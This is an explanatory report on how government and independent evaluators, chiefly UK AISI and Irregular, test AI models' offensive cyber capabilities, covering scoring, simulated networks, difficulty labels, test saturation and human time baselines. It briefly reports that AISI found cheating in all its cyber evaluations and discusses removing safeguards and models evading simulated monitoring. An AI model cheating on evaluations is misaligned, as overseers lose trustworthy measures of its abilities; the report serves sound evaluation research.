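# How sound are independent and government evaluations of AI cyber capabilities?

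## What is a cyber capability evaluation, and who carries one out?

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an AI model performs tasks that a cyberattack requires, such as finding a flaw in a program or moving from one computer in a network to another. Government institutes, non-profit groups and private companies run these tests, often before a model's public release. Two government bodies publish much of the work: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. AI companies use the results to decide on what terms to release a model, and security agencies use them to advise others.

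### One attempt, from task to score

In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release. The American institute used 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark that collects tasks from four hacking competitions (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). A CTF task is a self-contained security puzzle. Its designer hides a string of characters, the flag, in a small computer system, and whoever produces the string has solved the puzzle. A program can check the answer, so evaluators can run hundreds of attempts without a human judge.

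A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators connect it to software, called a scaffold, that lets it act. At each step, the scaffold sends the model a description of the task, a list of the available tools and a record of the previous steps. It then extracts the command from the model's reply, runs it in an isolated virtual environment and adds the output to the record. The tools for o1 included a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and a program for taking apart compiled software. The default prompt in the British half of the evaluation did little more than give the flag's address and ask the model to find it.

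Testers have to limit how long the loop runs. The American testers stopped each attempt after 100 messages. Many later tests instead set a token budget, which caps the amount of text a model may process in one attempt (a token is a short piece of text). By April 2026 AISI was allowing up to 100 million tokens. The limit affects the result. Late in its 100 messages, o1 was still solving more tasks, while the other models in the comparison had mostly levelled off.

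The model tried each of the 40 tasks ten times, and there are two common ways to score the results. Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that succeed. Pass@10 is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in ten attempts. A task solved only once counts as a tenth of a task in Pass@1 and as a whole task in Pass@10. o1 scored 34.5% on Pass@1 and 45% on Pass@10. The institutes prefer Pass@10 because a user can often see at once whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't. That reasoning seems right for a puzzle on the user's own machine, but less obviously right for a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

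Before the full test, staff ran trial versions on a separate set of tasks, read the results, and fixed prompts and tools. They then ran the full test, found more faults, and ran it again. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for this effort to bring out a model's full ability. It mattered because the early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and without the fixes the test would have measured those faults. But the testers tried only one type of scaffold and spent far less than a human expert would have cost, and UK AISI declined to estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities.

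Evaluators also often have to deal with safeguards, meaning the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and the filters that block such requests. Developers frequently switch them off for capability tests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Safeguards also fail. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse. And anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can try to train the refusals away. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, describes tests at three points: before safeguards are added, to find the model's maximum ability; after they are added, to see how much they reduce it; and again close to release. A test without safeguards measures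 a model that ordinary users never get, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) includes this caveat about its own results.

Each CTF task tests one or a few skills. To test whether a model can combine many skills in sequence, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The full attack takes 32 steps, and a model can earn partial credit for completing some of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

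### Alone, with a person, and in the world

All of the scores so far answer one question: what can the model do alone? People often read them as answers to two others.

Evaluators use the term uplift for how much a model helps a person. Measuring it takes a controlled trial in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with, say, a search engine. The result can differ from how well the model performs alone. A model that fails every task alone may still save an expert a day's work, and one that succeeds may add little for an expert who would have succeeded anyway. In their report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI describe a test that falls between measuring uplift and testing the model alone. British testers took tasks that the model had failed and gave it hints, or stepped in when it got stuck, to find the least help it needed to finish. On one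 network task the model mapped every device and drew up a correct plan but could not carry the plan out, even with an operator's help. That is informative, but it measures how much a person must help the model rather than how much the model helps a person.

The remaining question is how much real-world harm is likely, and the evidence for that comes from incidents. In September, five months after a model first completed The Last Ones, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the attackers were exploiting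 familiar weaknesses, and the agency attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Price and availability seem to have mattered at least as much as the peak ability that a test of the newest model measures.

### The evaluators and what they depend on

AISI is a publicly funded research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Companies voluntarily give it early access to their unreleased models, but that access can be brief. For example, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-6 Astra, from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

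CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also works through agreements with developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements too. These allow developers to hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Both government evaluators depend on politicians for money and priorities, and on companies for early access to models, except open-weight models, which they can download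 without asking.

METR, a non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete, is funded by donations. It does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does accept free model access and tokens from those companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has given this as one reason the group is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives." Epoch AI, a non-profit that compiles and analyses results across many benchmarks, relies on large donors and lists a single grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. RAND is a much older American non-profit that does policy research, funded largely by government contracts and grants. Lyptus Research is a small research group that studies the length of cyber tasks that models can complete.

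Irregular, by contrast, is a commercial security company whose customers include AI developers. Readers therefore have reason to ask who commissioned a given report, though payment from a developer does not make a test wrong. Such a company may also get deeper access than a charity would.

The evaluators on this list also have ties to one another. METR is a partner of AISI, AISI has published joint work with both Irregular and CAISI, and most of the evaluators depend on the goodwill of the same few developers. Agreement between two evaluators is weaker evidence if they share tasks, software or access terms.

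### From 2023 to the reports of 2026

AISI began working on these tests in 2023. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before release, and in May it published its first technical results. An agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024 led to two joint pre-deployment reports, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and o1 in December.

For both models, the British side used 47 tasks, 15 public and 32 private, and had experts grade each by the human skill it would take. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90% of the easiest group at least once in ten tries. These tasks were set at the level of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little security knowledge. It solved 36% of the 14 tasks at the next level, that of an apprentice with one to three years in the profession. OpenAI's o1 solved 79% at the easier level. For the apprentice level, the o1 report gives o1's score as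 46% in its summary and 36% in its body. It gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as 46% in both places, so the two models are level on the first figure and o1 trails on the second. The o1 report has only 13 tasks at that level, so each one counts for almost eight percentage points, and an error of little more than one task is enough to change the ranking.

Those reports described models that struggled with apprentice-level tasks, but the 2026 publications described much more capable models. In April AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, and soon afterwards that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish one of its ranges. In July it estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. On 1 December it published results for Zero Energy, a range that it had spent five months designing, building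 and securing. This time the range had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished.

Findings like these now affect model releases and government security advice. OpenAI's release rules sort models by cyber ability. Its "Critical" level covers a model that can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or devise and execute new attack strategies against hardened targets from a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, which obliged it to add safeguards before release, and AISI judged that the Zero Energy results support that rating for both Astra models. The NCSC responded to the same results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*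 (2026). It advised organisations to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' summary in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Governments also want to know how rival countries' AI models compare with their own. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the cyber ability of this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, at about the level of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February.

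### From a score to a conclusion

Each of these decisions requires several inferences from a score. An evaluator uses the score to infer the model's ability on the tested tasks, then on similar tasks, then in real attacks, and finally the risk. Each inference needs its own evidence, and a report can be sound on one and weak on the next.

A score can be too low or too high even as a measure of ability on the tasks themselves. In the 2024 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. The testers caught these cases and manually counted them as successes. Otherwise, the score would have been too low. Cheating can make a score too high, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

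Whether success carries over to similar tasks depends partly on which tasks were sampled. The 45% for o1 has a standard error of eight points, because the model might have done better or worse on another 40 puzzles. Whether success carries over also depends on what the model saw in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the material, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This result addresses the worry about memorised answers, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of target because all 20 flaws were in the V8 engine, which runs code in web browsers.

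It is harder to infer how a model would perform in real attacks. Earlier in 2026 AISI acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy is more realistic, but evaluators do not agree on what a well-defended target is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while AISI took the same model's success as support for a rating that OpenAI defines in terms of hardened targets. Both may be right, since a network can follow many good security practices without being fully hardened, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that there is limited consensus on what counts as best practice.

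Risk also depends on who can get the model, whether its safeguards hold, what an attack costs and how fast defenders respond, which success rates don't measure. AISI reports some of this. One GPT-6.2 Astra run through Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of model usage, which arguably matters as much to an attacker as the 12 successes out of 12. In 2024 the two institutes did not infer risk from their results. In both joint reports, they warned readers not to treat the results as an indication that a system is safe or appropriate for release, and added that assessing risk requires considering a range of factors that the tests did not cover.

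## What tasks are the models given, and what do those tasks leave out?

Cyber evaluations range from a puzzle on one small server to a search for unknown flaws in a current phone. The closer a task comes to a real attack, the harder it is to build, score and repeat. AISI and Irregular have each given up more realism in some tasks than in others.

### Single skills

AISI's largest collection of tests is its narrow cyber suite, which had 96 tasks by July 2026. These self-contained tasks cover skills such as taking a compiled program apart, breaking weak cryptography or attacking a website. AISI uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the 70 into four levels by the experience a person would typically need: 18 are for a technical non-expert, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to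 ten years in the field, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. The two lowest levels are the ones from the 2024 reports.

AISI has not defined these labels consistently across its publications. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines an apprentice as having less than one year of experience, rather than one to three. The labels are also easy to misread. A model that solves expert-level tasks can do some things that usually take an expert, but an expert's job also includes a great deal that no self-contained task covers.

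AISI chose this format partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) recalled that many evaluators in 2023 were still grading models' answers to questions, while AISI went straight to puzzles that a program can mark. AISI commissioned some of its own puzzles because players post solutions to public ones online and because it wanted tasks that matched the threats it was worried about.

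Success on such a task is good evidence that the model has the skill being tested, but weak evidence that it could use that skill inside a real company. Ghanem gave several reasons. Most puzzles run on Linux, while corporate networks also use Windows. A puzzle typically has a few connected containers (lightweight simulated computers) that can all reach each other, so the solver has little to explore and meets few false leads. Puzzle designers also leave out the parts of an attack that would bore human players. Ghanem suspected that the difference between people and models matters most in those parts.

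Models have nonetheless improved quickly on the suite. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

### Two simulated networks

In the spring of 2026 AISI had two cyber ranges for testing such skills in combination, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* is based on them. In a statement in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanked SpecterOps, a security company that sells such ranges, for its expertise in designing and building them.

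The network in The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. The attack has 32 sequential steps, from surveying the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in, and nobody defends the network.

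Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but in April 2026 it failed to complete Cooling Tower. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed Cooling Tower. AISI now reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

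Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. If two equally capable models had ten attempts each and managed nine completions between them, the nine would split 6 to 3 or more unevenly over a third of the time. The Last Ones completions alone therefore don't establish that the newer Mythos checkpoint was better than the older one, though the newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes that more likely. The change in GPT-5.5's result from 2 to 3 is no more than one would expect from running the same model twice.

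### Steps and completions

AISI reports both how often a model completes a range and how many steps it completes on average. Completion is the outcome an attacker wants, but a run that fails at step 31 lowers the completion rate as much as one that fails at step 1. Counting steps is useful for comparing models that never finish. Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed The Last Ones, but Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

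Average step counts can hide large differences between runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps in April, six more than Opus 4.6. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only about two more than Opus 4.6's average. The three complete runs account for nearly five of the six extra steps, so the higher average doesn't mean that Mythos Preview reliably got six steps further.

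The steps may also differ in difficulty, so going from step 10 to step 16 may not be as hard as going from step 16 to step 22. And because the steps come in sequence, a model that gets stuck on one is never tested on the later ones. When Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April, AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, since it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. AISI has also said that step counts don't show why a model stalls. The model may lack the cyber skill for that step, or it may be unable to sustain a long plan. Evaluators could learn more by starting some runs partway along the sequence.

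Irregular's *Offense at Scale* raises a different objection to completion rates, arguing that a focus on whether a model can finish an attack alone obscures its progress on the steps that used to require rare expertise. An attacker can leave those steps to the model and do the rest themselves. If that is right, a completion rate of zero is poor evidence that a model poses little risk. AISI's step count only partly answers the objection, because it measures how far a model gets alone, and the steps on which the model would save a person the most time may come after the point where it stops.

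### Real software

Another limitation of a range like The Last Ones is that its designers planted the weaknesses. A model that finds them might do worse on a commercial product whose engineers have spent years removing flaws, and where nobody knows whether a usable one remains.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of challenges that use real phones, routers, databases and other software, which the company hosts for testing. For each challenge, Irregular fixes the model's starting position, tools and objective, such as reading a protected file, but doesn't plant a flaw or tell the model where to look. A program can still verify success, because Irregular places a hidden value in the system that the model can obtain only by achieving the objective. Some challenges use an old version of a product with a publicly known flaw, which the model has to turn into a working attack. Irregular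 marks these challenges separately because they don't test whether a model can discover flaws.

Working with OpenAI, Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and the Atomic Challenges, and compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attack scenarios, while the Atomic Challenges are 22 narrower tasks in three areas. The table gives Irregular's success rates.

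| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in a widely deployed database system, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. These are strong results because Astra could not have memorised solutions to problems that nobody had solved, and because the same flaws exist in copies of these products outside the laboratory.

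Failures on FrontierCyber are harder to interpret than failures on The Last Ones. The Last Ones is designed to be solvable, so a model that doesn't finish it has fallen short. A FrontierCyber challenge may have no solution, or none that any attacker could find in the time allowed. This is especially true of challenges in the Elite band, where neither model solved any.

Tests that use real products also sometimes disable their normal protections. In the browser challenge, Irregular switched off the content sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after taking over part of the browser. Irregular acknowledged that the flaw Astra found would not be enough to compromise a browser with ordinary settings.

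### What does "Hard" mean?

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Sol did slightly better on each successive difficulty band until Elite. If the labels measured difficulty for these models, success rates should have fallen as the labeled difficulty rose.

Irregular assigns the labels before any model attempts a challenge. It considers, among other things, the programming language, the complexity of the system, how closely security researchers have already examined it, how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine, and how strong the protections are. Since nobody knows the solution, the label is a forecast. Irregular acknowledges that individual forecasts can be wrong and advises readers to judge a model by its results across the whole suite. It also compares the forecasts with how models perform.

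Chance could explain the reversal. Astra scored nine points higher on Hard than on Medium, but the suite has only 226 challenges. Even if they were split evenly between those two bands, which is about the best case for detecting a difference, the gap would be less than one and a half standard errors, counting each challenge as either solved or unsolved. A different selection of challenges could easily have reversed it. Sol's results add little, because its scores on the two bands differed by only two points and came from the same challenges.

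So the results give no support for the intended order of Irregular's Medium and Hard challenges, though they don't show that the Hard ones are easier either. This matters because Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest level of difficulty it can reach, which works best if a model that can reach one level can usually manage the levels below. Astra scored 39% on Hard but failed 70% of the Medium challenges, so its Hard score doesn't imply that it has mastered Medium. Sol's scores had almost no relation to the difficulty labels. The clearest support for the labels is Astra's 63% on Easy, more than twice its score on Medium.

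A deeper problem may be that tasks that are hard for people aren't always hard for models. AISI has observed that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. For example, a large, unfamiliar codebase may be more of a deterrent to a researcher with a week to spare than to a model that can read quickly. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which explains how the company scores multi-stage scenarios, says that the scores refer to difficulty for humans and that difficulty for models is a less established concept.

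SOLVE+ also shows how much a label can depend on the way evaluators combine scores. It divides a scenario into steps and scores each step from 0 to 10 on up to five capabilities, such as developing an exploit or staying hidden. If a step requires two capabilities with scores a and b, its combined score is ln(eᵃ + eᵇ − 1), so the harder capability largely determines the result. For example, two capabilities scored at 3.0 give a combined score of 3.7. SOLVE+ combines the step scores in the same way, then adds at most two points for the planning needed to connect the steps.

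Irregular's worked example is a ten-step imitation of operations by APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scores 3.4, and the Easy band runs up to 3.9, so every step is Easy. The whole scenario, however, scores 5.4, which is Medium. That rating may be fair for a long operation, but it means a model can complete a Medium scenario by completing only Easy steps. Irregular therefore recommends publishing each step's score alongside the total.

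Difficulty labels also aren't comparable across suites. Three suites include a level called "Hard", but their scales differ. An older set of challenges from Irregular has five levels, starting with "Strawman". SOLVE+ has four, the highest being "Expert". FrontierCyber's highest is "Elite", and it bases its bands on forecasts about real products.

### What the tests leave out, and why

AISI's two ranges left out the break-in itself as well as active defences. They also had no users inside for the model to deceive, as Ghanem said in 2025 of the ranges AISI was then building. In a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, CAISI (2026) added that The Last Ones "contains an intentional attack path".

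The evaluators have given reasons for most of these choices. On initial access, Ghanem said that attackers have many ways to get into a network and that AISI was more interested in what a model could do once inside. AISI had also cut back on human trials of phishing and fraud. It considered those risks real, but thought the evidence for them was good enough that its staff should work on something else. These reasons are sensible, but the choices limit what the results mean. A completion rate of 60% applies to attackers who are already inside the network. To get the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish, that rate would have to be multiplied by the chance of getting in, which the ranges don't measure.

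The absence of defenders is harder to justify on principle, and AISI hasn't tried to. In February 2025 Ghanem said that a model's ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing to check, and described plans for ranges with realistic defensive tools. Fourteen months later the ranges in use still had none. The obstacles seem to have been practical. A realistic range needs machines with different operating systems, firewalls between them, and clues in one part of the network that make sense in another. AISI decided that ordinary container software couldn't support all this and moved to full virtual machines on its own servers. Ready-made ranges were mostly designed to train people, and often allowed only a narrow set of actions. Ghanem also noted that the engineers who know how to build better ranges are busy defending real networks.

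Planted attack paths are useful to evaluators because the designers know that a solution exists and roughly how hard it is, every model faces the same problem, and a program can record progress along the way. SpecterOps advertises "known completion paths" as a feature of its ranges. Irregular did not use planted paths in FrontierCyber, and its difficulty labels are less reliable as a result.

AISI says the omissions make its ranges easier than real environments, and Irregular's Atomic Challenges offer some evidence of how much harder detection could make an attack. Astra had perfect scores in network attack simulation and in finding and exploiting flaws. Evasion, which AISI's ranges didn't test, was the one area where it hardly improved on the older model, Sol, scoring only 52%. With only 22 challenges across the three areas, this result is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to assume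 that evasion improves at the same pace as other skills.

SOLVE+ calls staying hidden the main thing that compounds the difficulty of cyber work, yet stealth usually has a small effect on the scores its formula produces. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development rises only to 3.2 if it also requires stealth scored at 1.9. In the APT29 example, stealth made a negligible difference to the scores of the two hardest steps. The formula may be accurate for people but not for models. To find out, evaluators would have to run models on the same range with and without monitoring and compare the results.

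Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* includes some of the missing elements. Irregular says it studies real incidents, works out the decisions the attackers faced and rebuilds the situation in a new environment. The environments include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees, some warier than others. Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios, so models can evidently get past some simulated defences. But Irregular keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't judge how sensitive the monitoring was. Irregular also acknowledges that a simulation can't fully reproduce defensive dynamics or human behaviour.

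FrontierCyber, by contrast, includes a phone's real built-in protections, but nobody monitors the phone for signs of an attack. Irregular mentions alerts and monitoring only as a possible extension. AISI has addressed some of these gaps in harder ranges such as Zero Energy.

Some of the omissions make the tests harder than real attacks. A model in a range has to defeat one particular network without help. A criminal can try many networks and concentrate on the weakest. *Offense at Scale* likewise observes that attackers can choose the weakest spot while defenders must protect every spot. A criminal can also take over when the model gets stuck. A model that fails against a well-defended range could therefore still make attacks on poorly defended companies much cheaper.

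### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that the results no longer show which is better. AISI's narrow suite was largely saturated for the best models by May 2026. Six of its tasks would take an expert more than eight hours, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI could infer from these results that both models could solve its hardest tasks, but not how much harder a task either could solve, or which model was better.

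Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* also reported that some recent models had mostly saturated its task-based tests, including tasks rated as hard, and presented scenarios as the replacement. In the Atomic results in the table, for example, Sol already scored 94% in network attack simulation, so Astra could score at most six percentage points higher, however much better it was.

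Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted Stanford's AI Index: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 it considered those benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells AI-run attack testing and had used extra training and human expertise, so its results don't show what an ordinary user would get from a standard model. "Useless" is also too strong, because, as Irregular points out, evaluators can still use a saturated test to confirm that a model has reached a certain level, to notice if a new version has got worse, or to compare weaker models. In July, for example, AISI used the narrow suite to measure how far open-weight models trailed closed ones.

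The ranges are also becoming too easy for the most capable models. In April AISI warned that environments without defences would soon be too easy to tell these models apart. By July four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and CAISI reported that the most capable American models reached 28.5 of the 32 steps on average. Even Kimi K3, whose weights were about to be released, completed it once in ten attempts. Models still had some room to improve their completion rate, but very little to improve their step count.

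AISI, Irregular and others are building harder tests, but a harder test can go from impossible to solved within one generation of models. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, AISI's newest published range, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. The range therefore clearly distinguished those two models but could not distinguish Astra from its successor. Evaluators can reduce this risk by including tasks with a wide spread of difficulty, as Irregular does with its four difficulty bands.

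New tests also make it harder to track progress over time, because a score on a new suite can't extend a trend on an old one. AISI keeps its 70 older tasks in use for this reason. The problem is worse for FrontierCyber, because companies patch their products and researchers publish flaws. Irregular therefore freezes the suite in dated snapshots and compares models only on the same snapshot and at the same time. Runs in June and September aren't comparable even on an unchanged snapshot, since someone may have published a solution in between.

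## What human performance are the models compared with?

Evaluators have to keep replacing tests that become too easy, so they need a unit that works across tests. They usually choose human effort, measured by the time or experience a person would need, or by the cost of the work. AISI argues that human baselines measure a task's difficulty more objectively than the alternatives. Human baselines also help people outside the field understand a score, since someone who has never seen AISI's tasks can still picture a day of an expert's work.

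The human figures come from four sources. Some evaluators time experts on the tasks, and some ask experts to estimate how long the tasks would take. Others look up how quickly the first team solved a puzzle in a competition. A few run trials in which novices attempt the tasks with and without AI.

An error in the time a task is listed as taking a human expert makes a model that solves it look more or less capable than it is. For example, if a task listed at ten hours really takes an expert five, the model gets credit for twice the work it did. Evaluators use these times to compute a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert time, that the model completes with a stated probability. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is too, but the measured pace of progress is still right unless the error grows with the length of the task.

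### Experts with a stopwatch

In May 2026 AISI reported that it had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite and used expert estimates for the rest. The suite had 95 tasks that spring, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so AISI had timings for at least 32 and estimates for up to 63.

AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, of eight to twelve hours each. The best models now solve nearly all the shorter tasks, so any claim about how long a task these models can handle depends on those few timings and on some estimates.

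More timings would not be very expensive. Five successful timings of each of the six tasks would cost about $24,000 to $70,000 at $100 to $190 an hour, which is roughly what people with the necessary skills charge. It is probably harder to find people who can finish the tasks than to pay them.

Timing an expert is the most direct method, but the result depends on the expert. AISI concedes that other people could have been faster or slower than the ones it timed. A cryptography specialist may need an hour for a puzzle that would take a web specialist a day, so an evaluator who matches people to tasks will get shorter times and make the models look worse. Someone who has already seen a similar puzzle will also be too fast. An expert who first has to learn the evaluator's tools will be too slow, and experts paid by the hour have no reason to hurry.

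Estimates of how long a task takes people can also be too low if evaluators leave out failed attempts. Suppose three experts get eight hours each for a task. One finishes in five hours and the other two run out of time. The average time of the successful attempts is five hours, although two of the three experts needed more than eight. Reporting five hours makes the task look easier than it is, and a model that solves it look less capable. The error is likely to be largest on long tasks, where more people give up. Evaluators can record each failure as "more than eight hours" and use statistical methods designed for incomplete times. They can also divide the total hours worked by the number of successes, which here gives 21 hours per solution.

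Estimates avoid the problem of failed attempts, because nobody has to finish the task. But an estimate may be too low if the expert has read the solution and forgets how long it takes to find, or too high if the expert hasn't read it and overlooks a shortcut. AISI says only that its estimates could be too high or too low. It could find out which by asking its estimators to judge how long tasks take when other experts have already been timed completing them.

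AISI's four difficulty levels are an even looser comparison, because they don't include a human pass rate. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level tasks, but a real expert might score higher or lower on the same tasks, since few people are expert in every skill they cover.

### Competition records

Outside researchers without a budget have to get human completion times from other sources. Sean Peters, a software engineer, did so in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (July 2025), which he called a rough research note. He tested models on 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Only the 40 tasks from Cybench came with human times, which recorded how long the first team took to submit the flag in the original competition. The longest was 25 hours. Peters had hoped to collect full submission logs from other competitions, but most of the old websites had disappeared, and the people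 behind the datasets did not reply.

He therefore estimated the rest. He built 200 very short command-line tasks, timed some by hand and judged how long the others would take. For the remaining 312 tasks, he estimated a few times himself, asked Claude Opus 4 for more, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. For the hacking puzzles among these, he used the Cybench times as reference points. He acknowledged that as the tasks grew longer and more complex, he had to "lean heavily on AI support". A software engineer would find it hardest to notice errors in the AI's estimates on these long tasks.

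Competition times can overstate or understate how long a puzzle takes one expert to solve. They include any time the team spent on other puzzles before starting this one. They understate the work one person would need to do if several team members shared the puzzle, and they understate the time a typical expert would need because they record only the fastest team.

That last error can be large. Suppose 100 teams solve a puzzle, and about two-thirds of them take between half and twice the median time. If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median team will typically take almost six times as long as the fastest.

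Peters's results fit this explanation. His best models had a 50% time horizon of about six minutes, while METR had found about an hour for software engineering. He suggested that attack tasks may be harder for models, because one wrong step can ruin an attack and the model gets little feedback. He also suggested that the difference could come from the human times, since METR had timed hired software developers and his own times were based on elite competition teams. When a reader objected that first-solve times are not typical expert times, Peters agreed and said this could be a significant reason for his short horizons, because he had also based his estimates for other competition puzzles mainly on those times. The bias in the 40 measured times therefore probably carried over to his estimates for the 150 other puzzles.

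### Ten hired professionals

In November 2025 Peters announced that he and Jack Payne were extending the work. They planned to pay a security expert to estimate how long tasks take, and to check the estimates against competition times where available. They also wanted to add two benchmarks, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, because all of the longer tasks so far had been competition puzzles. The study Lyptus Research published in spring 2026 used these seven benchmarks, and ten professionals instead of one.

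Lyptus Research advertised for experts on an effective altruism website, in a post titled *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*. Experts could volunteer or earn up to $100 an hour, depending on experience. Lyptus asked for at least 6 to 12 hours of work, offered 30 or more to people whose skills were a strong match, and promised each person suitable tasks. Applications closed on 15 March. Three weeks later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the results in his newsletter.

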